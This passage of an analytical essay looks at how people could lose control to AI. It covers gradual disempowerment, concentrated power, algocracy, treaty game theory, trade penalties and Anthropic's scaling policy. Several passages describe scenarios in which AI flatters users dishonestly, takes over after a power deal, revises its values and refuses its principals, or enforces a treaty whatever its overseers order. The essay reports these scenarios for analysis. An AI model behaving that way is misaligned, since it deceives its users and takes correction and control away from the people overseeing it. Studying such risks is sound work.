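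Other ways of losing control depend on AI that wants something for itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses AI-run companies with human owners, who might let a successful AI use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. A fully obedient AI would have no goals of its own to spend the salary on. Another *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rivals might have to accept similar deals to keep up. This scenario also makes little sense with obedient AI, which has no reason to demand such a deal. The co-author is partly concerned that people will knowingly build AI that seeks power.

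Davidson tried to build a better version of the argument, one in which alignment is solved. In this version, AI companies find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, and governments prefer AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. The companies don't want to admit that their products are untruthful, so their own staff use them too. When disaster approaches, hardly anyone gets a warning. A few people still use truthful AI, but they own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

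Davidson found the scenario of flattering AI more convincing than expected but still unlikely. AI has to be accurate wherever users can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to other subjects. A flattering AI is obedient if obedience means telling users what they want to hear today, but not if it means doing what they would want if they knew the consequences.

Kulveit and colleagues say that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems between the people they serve. One of them imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might rush to make binding threats first, or the weaker side might reject a power-sharing deal because it is too complicated to trust. This author is unsure whether AI representatives would solve such problems, and thinks it depends on whether the problems get easier or harder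 when everyone becomes smarter together.

Obedient AI can also give bad advice. In a variation on Critch's war story, two governments trust their military AI's advice on retaliation because it does well at everything else. The AI honestly recommends making retaliation automatic, and a war starts that neither side wanted. A critic replied that AI capable enough to be trusted with such weapons should be able to forecast that risk. The scenario involves no disobedience, but it depends on leaders overestimating their AI, and better testing might prevent it.

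### When a few people keep control

Even if owners stay in charge, most people may not. Davidson considers this the more convincing version of gradual disempowerment. If wages disappear and a small part of the population owns most of the capital, economic power moves to that group without anyone having to seize it.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how this could happen using a model of bargaining. The model is mainly about AI with its own goals, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is the people who control it. Suppose those controllers care nothing about anyone else. They will leave everyone else as well off as before AI only if

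x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of all resources that other people need to be as well off as before. θ measures the controllers' independence, meaning the fraction of their output they could still produce without anyone else's cooperation. γ is the damage other people could do to them if bargaining failed, as a fraction of that output.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in ordinary people's hands, so that they need only one-fifth of those resources and x is 0.2. If the controllers can produce 60 per cent of their output alone, cooperation is worth 0.4 to them, so they have a reason to leave other people the 0.2 they need. If the controllers can produce 90 per cent alone, cooperation is worth only 0.1, and they no longer have that reason. If other people could then cut the controllers' output by 15 per cent, perhaps through strikes, the right-hand side would rise to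 0.25, and a deal would be possible again. A deal would still not be certain, because controllers with enough bargaining power can push other people below their old standard of living even while depending on them.

Not everyone who supplies something useful has this leverage. If the controllers can buy the same work or materials from several groups, each group undercuts the others until it gets no more than it would get without a deal. A small group that controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, can hold out longer than the rest of the population.

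Growth could make people cheap to support. If AI made resources 100 times as productive, people would need only 1 per cent of those resources to be as well off as before. Mohseni accepts that growth lowers how much goodwill people need, but points out that it gives controllers with no goodwill no reason to share. Human controllers would probably have some goodwill, since most people care about someone besides themselves, but a population that depends on it can lose its income if the controllers change their minds.

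*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself prove that people will lose power permanently. Someone who predicts that outcome has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or other means of correction fail. One possible explanation, based on Mohseni's model, is that these institutions restrain powerful people only while they can impose costs that are large compared with what AI produces.

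Concentration of power and a race between firms call for different remedies. The two building suppliers would both gain from a rule that made them keep their managers, but people who control most of the world's AI may lose from a rule that makes them share it. Requiring a human to approve each decision would not help much, since that human could work for the people who control the AI.

### Whether people should decide when a machine decides better

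Some philosophers think people would lose something even if AI made better public decisions than humans do and everyone shared the benefits. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms that limit how people can take part in decisions. Danaher argues that public decisions with legal force are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Relying more on algorithms reduces participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better.

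Citizens need to understand more than an algorithm's general purpose, but they don't need a complete technical description. For example, if an algorithm picks people for tax audits, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely tax evaders. That is difficult if companies keep the algorithm secret, if it learned its rules from data, or if its results depend on many other programs.

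People who judge governments only by their results would reject Danaher's premise. Danaher thinks that results matter, but refuses to judge by them alone because doing so could justify cruelty to a witness if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. An algorithm could catch more tax evaders, and could be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices if its designers took care not to build in the same prejudices. Danaher therefore wants to weigh the loss of participation against these benefits rather than ban such systems.

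Another objection is that citizens already rely on experts to explain complicated laws. Danaher answers that this reliance is a compromise that should be improved on if possible, and that AI could widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

Davidson suggests closing that gap by giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Danaher doubted in 2016 that personal assistants would restore participation, partly because citizens would depend on the assistants' designers. An obedient assistant would ease that worry because it would serve only its user. But it would not resolve Danaher's other doubt, that citizens might get the best results by accepting whatever their assistants recommend, and would then be taking part in name only. Similarly, in chess matches between teams that paired people with computers, strong human players sometimes did worse because they overruled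 the computer too often.

Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, gives a different reason to value self-government. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to it do not apply to rule by AI, but that one other objection applies to all forms of epistocracy. This objection is that people need the chance to achieve something morally important together. If an AI ends an injustice for a country, its citizens miss the achievement of ending it themselves by campaigning and voting. The objection could be outweighed if the injustice were terrible and the AI could end it decades sooner.

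People may also need to be able to resist whoever governs them. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the algorithmic city, that this ability matters most under the flawed governments people have now, but would probably still matter under an ideal democratic one. It is also a practical safeguard, because a decision-maker that now makes better decisions than people may not always do so.

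On the other side, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. Its writer, Matthew Adelstein, told the research organisation Forethought that permanently fixing today's human values would be a catastrophe. Forethought's follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI fell short of that, the essay says, it would probably get closer than people would.

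But the AI that Adelstein wants would change its values as it reflected, so it might refuse to do what its principals wanted. Obedient AI would carry out its principals' moral mistakes more effectively. Davidson's case for handing over to AI rests partly on competence, so it still applies to obedient AI, but the hope that AI will correct human values does not apply to AI that simply obeys.

Danaher's objection is strongest for courts, tax authorities and other bodies that can force people to obey. A builder who dislikes an automated quote for bricks can go to another supplier, but a defendant cannot choose another court. The case for keeping people involved in a decision even when AI would decide better is therefore much weaker for most business decisions than for decisions by the state.

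## The case for a binding international rule

Even when a country's citizens want people to go on making certain decisions, foreign competition may make that expensive. The argument for a binding international rule starts from this problem and has four premises:

1. A firm or state that keeps people in its decisions loses business or military advantage to rivals that do not.
2. A government can impose the same rule on every firm within its borders, but not on firms or armies abroad.
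3. Rivals can promise each other to hold back, but each can drop its promise at no cost as soon as that pays.
4. An obligation that binds all the main rivals, and penalises those who break it, removes the disadvantage of keeping people in.

If all four hold, only such an obligation can keep human oversight in place where competition is strong.

The first premise describes the prisoner's dilemma of the two building suppliers. If the rivals are in a stag hunt instead, the argument fails at the third premise, because nobody gains by breaking a promise that the others keep.

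*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to accept the second premise. Customers can use an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere, a thief can copy one exactly, and governments may relax their rules to give their own firms an edge. Firms under strict rules sometimes lobby for equally strict rules abroad, which may be one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. But national law is enough where the rivals are all in one country. A hospital in Lyon that has a doctor check every AI diagnosis loses few patients to a hospital in Seoul, so France could require such checks without a treaty.

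The early climate pledges described in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), by the economist Scott Barrett, support the third premise. In 1988, participants at a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg pledged to meet that target, and all missed it. By 2004, global emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Before the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8 per cent. Still, "at no cost" is too strong for some promises, since an AI company that drops a public pledge may lose customers or staff.

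### Who wants a binding rule, and why

The campaign for a treaty is furthest along for autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues for one in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It expects these weapons to harm more civilians and to make it harder for armies to obey the law, and it objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. It also argues that clear rules would spare developers legal risks and costly redesigns.

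In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for binding rules. They warned that the world was close to letting machines target people, which they called "a moral red line", and that it was becoming harder to hold anyone responsible for mistakes. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

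These reasons are mostly humanitarian and moral. Competition appears as a reason to act quickly, when the ICRC mentions an arms race and Guterres and Spoljaric describe a race towards greater autonomy. They came closest to the argument from competition in an earlier appeal, reported by Global Issues in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), where they said that international red lines "will benefit all States".

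The moral argument and the argument from competition support different treaties. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, a country should not allow it even if its rivals do, so a treaty can be worth joining without them. Most countries have joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China have not. The argument from competition supports only a treaty that the main rivals join. An air force might have no moral objection to automatic air defences and still prefer that nobody had them, because everyone would then have more time to check an alarm. If its strongest rival stayed out of the treaty, the air force would be in the same position as a building supplier that keeps its manager when no competitor does.

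Much of the humanitarian case for a binding rule applies to obedient AI. The ICRC worries that users will not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. An obedient weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier raises that problem as much as a disobedient one does.

Russia and the United States are among the states opposing a new treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW talks require consensus, and the ICRC (2026) reported with regret that the members' review conference failed to agree in November 2026 to start negotiations.

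Competition plays a larger part in the argument about civilian AI. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten review recent proposals and give three reasons to prefer international agreements to national law: the harms cross borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. But the proposals mostly concern misuse of AI and AI that escapes human control, and only misuse remains a danger if AI is obedient. The review leaves out risks to jobs and equality because the proposals do not directly apply to them. Someone who argues for keeping managers involved in ordinary business decisions can therefore use this literature's reasoning about competition, but not much of its evidence of harm.

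### Why states stay out of demanding treaties

Agreeing on the wording of a rule would not be enough. Barrett thinks a successful treaty must attract enough members, get them to comply, and require them to do something substantial, all at once. Nearly every country joined the first UN climate treaty and complied with it perfectly, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, and the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and its government gave up on reaching the target even though it was still legally binding.

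No third party can enforce such agreements, as Barrett noted in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), so they last only if no member gains by leaving or cheating once the others respond. The threatened response must also be in the others' interest, because a threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt them more than ignoring the offence.

Barrett turned this into a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). One of its examples, with five identical countries, fits the building trade well. Suppose each country decides whether to require human approval of large deals. Adopting the requirement lowers a country's own payoff by 4 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 3. With only two countries, this is the building suppliers' dilemma with 1 subtracted from every number. The next table shows what happens if only the treaty's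 members adopt the requirement.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The five countries do best as a group if all of them join. But a country that leaves the full treaty gets 12 instead of 11. The other four could punish it by dropping the requirement too, but they would then fall from 8 to 0, so the country that leaves can predict that they will keep the requirement. A fourth member has the same reason to leave, and then a third.

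The treaty stops at two members. If one left, the other would get minus 1 by keeping the requirement alone, so it would drop the requirement too, and both would end up with 0. A member would therefore lose 2 by leaving, so both stay. The treaty lasts, but the five countries get 22 together when they could have had 55.

In general, a stable treaty of this kind has the smallest number of members that do better by cooperating than by giving up. If each country that adopts the requirement loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d, that number is the smallest whole number above c/d. Here c/d is 4/3, so the number is two. It stays at two however many countries there are. With 150 countries, full cooperation would bring each of them 446, but only two would join.

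Now suppose complying costs a country 149 and gives each of the 150 countries a benefit of 1. All 150 can sustain this treaty, because if one leaves, the rest no longer gain anything by continuing to comply. But each country's net gain from the treaty is only 1. Barrett concludes that large numbers of countries can fully cooperate only when they have little to gain from it.

Countries in this part of Barrett's model always keep their promises, so the problem is that they prefer to stay outside an agreement and leave the burden to others. The model also assumes that countries are identical and can punish each other only by withdrawing their own cooperation.

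The model is more encouraging for a binding rule on AI when only two countries are involved. Two countries facing a prisoner's dilemma can always sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future, because neither can leave without ending the agreement. If the United States and China were the only serious rivals in some military use of AI, a treaty between them would not have to overcome the temptation to free-ride on a large group. Each country would still have to detect when the other stopped keeping people in the decision.

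### How trade penalties change the choice

Treaty members can also punish outsiders without dropping their own oversight, for instance by restricting trade. Suppose each of ten states gains 5 by dropping human oversight, whatever the others do, but all ten would rather everyone kept it than everyone dropped it. They draft a treaty that requires oversight, and each member restricts trade with every outsider, which lowers that outsider's payoff by 1. A state that joins gives up the gain of 5 but avoids the penalties.

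| Other states in the treaty | Gain from dropping oversight | Trade losses if outside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Stay out |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | Join |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | Join |

A state is better off joining once six others have joined. If the treaty took effect with its first three members, each would give up 5 to avoid losses of 2, and would do better to leave. The treaty should therefore take effect only when a seventh state ratifies it. Until then, states that ratify give up nothing, because they don't have to keep any oversight yet. Afterwards, each of the seven has six fellow members and would lose 1 by leaving. The remaining three would each lose 7 and gain 5 by staying out, so they join as well. The seventh state can foresee this, so it is choosing between oversight in all ten states and oversight in none.

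The penalties have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Many real treaties set a minimum number of members and usually end up with more. Barrett takes this as a sign that the minimum mostly helps states coordinate. Cooperation in a stag hunt can also collapse after it has begun. In the example, the treaty would survive if three of the ten members left. If five left at once, each remaining member would face losses of only 4 outside the treaty, so it would gain by leaving too.

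Whether penalties work also depends on how much a state gains by dropping oversight. If the gain were 10, even nine members could not impose losses large enough to outweigh it. Trade penalties might therefore protect the building supplier's manager but not the officer who approves missile launches, if a government believes that a faster system could decide a war. Trade penalties also hurt the states that impose them, because their importers and exporters lose business. A member whose industry depends on an outsider's chips may quietly fail to impose the penalty.

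The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals between members and outsiders, and Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders. Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the main producers, and every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Qualifying members also received financial aid. However, Barrett points out that the benefits of banning the chemicals so outweighed the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even alone. If dropping human oversight of AI gives a competitive advantage, a treaty requiring oversight would start from a much worse position.

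Trade penalties can also make existing members comply. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin in December 2003. Neither side considered leaving the WTO, because both valued membership too much.

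But the United States kept its tariffs for more than a year before it complied. Barrett thinks such delays probably explain why it was willing to break the rules. A delay that long could do more damage under an AI treaty. A country that dropped human approval for eighteen months might win customers who never went back to their old suppliers, and by then its firms might have dismissed the people who knew how to do the job.

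### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries that have adopted and enforced them. Countries could use market access to enforce the standards, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and by refusing to export specialised chips to them. National regulators would deal directly with firms, which should make governments less afraid that foreign inspectors will steal their companies' secrets. In smaller countries that cannot afford a regulator, the organisation could monitor firms at the government's request.

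Aviation and shipping already work in a similar way. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country does not meet the safety standards of the UN's aviation agency. Ports can detain or turn away ships if the country responsible for them fails to meet international shipping standards.

Penalties usually depend on members being willing to impose them, and each member would rather leave the expense to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept importing from uncertified countries would then risk its own access to the members' markets. In the ten-state example, this makes it more likely that all the members impose the loss of 1. But the system depends on a few large markets. If one of them left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version could collapse.

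A group of countries could set this up through their own trade laws, without a treaty that gives the new organisation any legal powers. The proposal therefore supports the claim that rivals need penalties, but not the stronger claim that the penalties must come from international law. A treaty might make the penalties harder to abandon after an election, and it would help answer complaints that they are ordinary protectionism.

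The proposal does not cover military AI, where the campaign for a binding rule is strongest. Trager and colleagues want to begin with civilian uses because arms control tends to be slow and often fails, but they hope experience with civilian rules will eventually help with military ones.

The proposed standards would require licences for companies that train very large models, for the models themselves and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They don't cover human oversight of decisions, so a country could meet all of them while its building suppliers let AI close all their deals. To protect the managers, members would have to add a standard about who approves which decisions.

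Such a standard would be hard to enforce at a border, because a pallet of bricks looks the same whether a person or a machine approved the sale. Barrett describes the same problem with taxing imports by their carbon emissions, since two identical products from one country may have very different emissions. Certifying whole countries avoids tracing each pallet, but a government could pass the required law and never inspect anyone. Trager and colleagues therefore want the certifiers to judge results as well as legislation, as an international body that fights money laundering already does. Services are harder to control than goods, because a foreign AI system can advise a customer over the internet without anything passing through customs. Under the proposal, export controls would have to change to deal with software.

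### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined the results of earlier research on treaties of all kinds and found that only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team searched about 24,000 records, Hoffman told Nautilus in the interview *Do international treaties work?*, and found 224 relevant studies, of which 82 were good enough and detailed enough to include in the statistical analysis.

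Enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed able to improve results in other fields, such as the environment and human rights. This supports the fourth premise, which requires a penalty as well as an obligation, but it does not mean that any treaty with trade penalties will work. Trager and colleagues cite the research as showing that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to succeed, but a treaty about trade differs from a treaty about something else that uses trade penalties. In a trade treaty, each side wants the access that the other can take away. A rule on human oversight would have to get that leverage from another part of the countries' relationship.

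Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through long-term legal processes. If that holds for AI, a non-binding declaration might achieve part of what a treaty would by changing what governments consider acceptable, and a binding treaty might achieve nothing if it changed neither norms nor incentives.

Other researchers are less worried because states obey most of the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply because they accept a norm of keeping agreements. They also argued that treaties rarely provide for sanctions, that states rarely use them, and that sanctions probably don't work when states do use them.

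The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that treaties ask for little. In a passage quoted by Barrett, they write that "states are avoiding deep cooperation" because they are unable or unwilling to provide the enforcement it needs. Governments mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway. For example, a treaty might require a person to approve every deal above $1 million, but attract only countries that already require approval above $100,000. Compliance would be perfect, but the treaty would not save any manager's job.

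Barrett thinks both sides may be partly right. States may well keep the promises they make, as the Chayeses believe, but the world may still get very little cooperation, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom believe, because the states whose behaviour most needs to change do not sign. In that case, few violations would be poor evidence that a treaty on human oversight was working. Better evidence would be that countries that had been removing people from decisions joined and then stopped doing so.

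A treaty signed only by governments that already intend to keep officers in charge of their air defences could still have some value in a stag hunt, where each government needs only assurance that the others will do the same.

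## The case for remedies short of a treaty

Some writers accept that competition pushes people out of decisions but doubt that keeping them in requires a binding international rule. Leaders may want to stay in charge for reasons of their own, and rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other. National laws can reach foreign companies that want to sell in the country. AI systems might also negotiate agreements that people could not.

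### Leaders who want to stay in charge

Owners, generals and presidents usually like being in control, which changes the payoffs. In the building suppliers' dilemma, an owner gains 1 by removing the manager, whatever the rival does. If having a person approve large deals were worth 2 to the owner for its own sake, keeping the manager would always be the better choice, and the suppliers would not need a rule.

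Some experiments suggest that people value making their own decisions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of a game in which group members pay into a common fund and risk losing the rest of their money if the fund misses its target. Groups that let artificial agents play for them did better, yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. The agents also left some members much richer than others, and this inequality may explain the preference better than a desire for control does.

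In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson adds that leaders would have time to react. A coup may be over before anyone can resist it, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study the problem with AI's help. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work on this risk can wait.

The weakness of relying on self-interest is that the people who choose to delegate to AI are often not the people who are replaced. An owner who replaces a manager with AI still controls the firm. A president may even prefer obedient machines to officers who could refuse an order. A president acting out of self-interest might therefore keep the decision to go to war but remove the officers and judges who limit presidential power.

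The pressure to remove the manager can also grow as AI improves. If the gain from doing so rose from 1 to 3, a preference worth 2 would no longer be enough to keep the manager. Waiting also gives people's skills time to fade.

### Repeated dealings among a few rivals

Davidson also thinks the few people who lead the main AI powers and companies are very likely in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Each supplier can then keep its manager as long as its rival does, and remove its own for good if the rival cheats.

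Whether that threat works depends on how much the firms care about the future. Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one. If w is 0.5, a payoff of 3 is worth 1.5 today if it comes in the next round, and 0.75 if it comes in the round after that.

A firm that cheats gets 4 instead of 3, so it gains 1 in every round until its rival finds out. After that both firms remove their managers and it gets 1 instead of 3, so it loses 2 in every round. If the rival finds out after n rounds, the gains add up to (1 − wⁿ)/(1 − w) and the losses to 2wⁿ/(1 − w). Cheating does not pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which means

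wⁿ ≥ 1/3

w must be at least 1/3 if the rival notices after one round, and at least the cube root of 1/3, or about 0.69, if the rival takes three rounds to notice.

| Rounds before the rival notices | Smallest weight at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

These conditions can be easy to meet. If a round lasts a year and a government gives next year a weight of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for more than ten years. But the weight also has to reflect the chance that the game ends because the government falls or a new technology transforms the competition. If that chance is 40 per cent each year, the weight drops to 0.54, and two years of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile.

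Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the theory of repeated games requires patient players, no final round and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Ordinary firms may not meet them either. A supplier can easily see a rival's prices but may not know whether anyone still checks the rival's deals, and a supplier with fifty rivals cannot punish one without hurting the other forty-nine. More hopefully, Han and colleagues report that a few players who always cooperate can sustain cooperation among more selfish ones.

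The argument fails if one round of cheating wins the whole contest. Suppose the cheater gains such a lead that its rival can never punish it. The cheater then gets 4 in every later round, more than the 3 it would get by not cheating, so cheating is the better choice however much the players care about the future.

A mere chance of such a win also matters. If cheating has a probability p of winning outright, and the rival otherwise notices after one round, restraint requires

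w ≥ 1 / (3(1 − p))

If a player has an even chance of winning, w must be at least two-thirds to prevent cheating. If the chance is two-thirds or higher, a player who values the future even slightly less than the present will cheat.

Davidson's argument is fairly strong for ordinary business, where a building supplier can rarely destroy its rival in one season. It is much weaker for a weapon that might disable an enemy's forces in a week. Davidson imagines that, at worst, leaders could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems fought fiercely, and later take control of what those systems had won. But a leader whose systems lost would have nothing to take control of.

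### National laws that reach foreign firms

A country can make human oversight a condition of selling to its residents. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and it requires human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Suppose a foreign supplier earns $4 million a year in a country that requires human approval of large deals, and $6 million elsewhere. If it removed its managers everywhere, its profit elsewhere would rise by a fifth, or $1.2 million, but it would lose the $4 million, so it would do better to keep them. But if it can split its business, it will keep managers for customers in the strict country and remove them everywhere else.

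The law then protects decisions about the country's own residents, which may be all that its legislature wanted. It does not help the country's exporters if they must keep managers for foreign deals too, because they still compete abroad with firms that have no managers. It also has no effect on armed forces, which do not need access to an enemy's market.

Courts can help by making firms pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a supplier saves $80,000 a year by letting AI close deals without a manager, but the AI's mistakes cost customers an extra $100,000. The supplier will remove the manager if customers bear that loss, but not if a court makes the supplier pay for it. Liability raises b, the fraction of the harm that the firm bears, in the earlier formula for the gap between what competition produces and what would be best for everyone.

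Insurance can bring that cost forward. An insurer that expects more claims from unreviewed deals will charge more to cover them, and compulsory insurance would extend this incentive to firms too poor to pay damages. But insurers base premiums on expected claims rather than on human oversight, so if the AI makes fewer costly mistakes than the manager did, the premium will fall when the manager leaves.

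Liability also requires a victim who can prove a loss. A builder can sue over a bad delivery, but nobody can sue a single firm for the gradual loss of human influence over society. If that gradual loss is the main worry, a legislature would have to require oversight directly, which would bring back the problem of foreign competition.

### Declarations and military norms

States can also agree on standards without making them binding. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British-funded research programme K4DD, non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt and easier to adapt as technology changes. They attract more members because breaking them carries no built-in penalty, and they give companies and civil society a larger role. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, for example, applies to all of its more than 190 member states.

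States give up nothing by signing a declaration, and this is also the main objection to it, since a declaration does not change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. As with treaties, many states may have joined only because the commitments are weak.

Governments that prefer non-binding military norms don't argue only that existing law is sufficient. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions can spare civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate or letting them deactivate themselves. It said states should encourage such innovation instead of banning it, and in 2021 it proposed a code of conduct instead of a treaty. Russia warned in a 2017 paper that restrictions might hold back civilian technology based on the same research.

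These are arguments against strict rules of any kind, and they do not address the argument from competition. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians but does not generally require a person to approve each target, so two armies could both obey the law and still race to remove the officers who approve targets.

The United States launched its own alternative, a political declaration on military AI, in February 2023. More than fifty countries have since endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left this out. Governments can adapt a declaration like this within months, but for the same reason a rival cannot rely on it much.

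A declaration can still work where each side mainly needs reassurance. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If neither government would gain by automating that decision, they are in a stag hunt and the statement may be enough. If one of them came to believe automation would help it survive a first strike, it could ignore the statement without penalty.

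### Agreements between AI systems

AI systems might be able to solve the problem themselves. In the comments on Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design a successor that is better at cooperating. Kosoy added that an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself more cooperative even if it saw only a small chance that others would do the same.

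The suppliers' payoffs show why that might be true. Suppose each firm's AI can inspect the other's program, and Firm A switches to a system that keeps its manager if it can see that Firm B's system will do the same, and otherwise removes the manager. If Firm B has not made the same change, both managers go and Firm A gets 1, the same as it would have without the change. If Firm B has made the change, both managers stay and Firm A gets 3. The change therefore never lowers Firm A's payoff and may raise it by 2.

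This depends on reliable inspection. If Firm B's system only pretends to cooperate, Firm A keeps its manager alone and gets 0 instead of 1. With a 10 per cent chance of meeting a genuine cooperator, the change is worthwhile only if the chance of being fooled is below 20 per cent.

Obedience also makes an owner's promises hard to trust. Even if Firm A's AI can read every line of Firm B's program, it cannot predict what Firm B's owner will order next week, and an obedient system will follow the new order. To make a promise credible, the owner would have to give up the power to change the system's instructions. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), American and Chinese systems jointly design a third AI whose overriding task is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders it later receives. That AI would not obey either government, but the two governments would still have made a binding commitment, enforced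 by a machine instead of by trade penalties.

AI could help in less drastic ways, by finding terms that both sides would accept or by checking records. Davidson expects such help to make it easier for leaders to coordinate. Critch expected the parties not to reach a bargain without much more research on how AI systems can negotiate.

Obedient negotiators would also serve principals who negotiate in bad faith. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate to a machine, and preferred to let it cheat without explicitly telling it to. In other experiments, people readily exploited artificial agents and cooperated with them less than with human partners. AI-assisted bargaining therefore looks more like a way to write and enforce binding rules than a substitute for them.

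### A company's pledge under competition

The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides a test of whether voluntary promises last. The policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its own AI. It included a burdensome promise that rivals did not have to match, though it is not about whether managers should approve deals.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. A footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall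 risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old policy with the commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In the new policy, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could do the work of a large team of top AI researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

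| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Safeguards required | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
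| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Safeguards required | Match or exceed the rivals, with delays if needed |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

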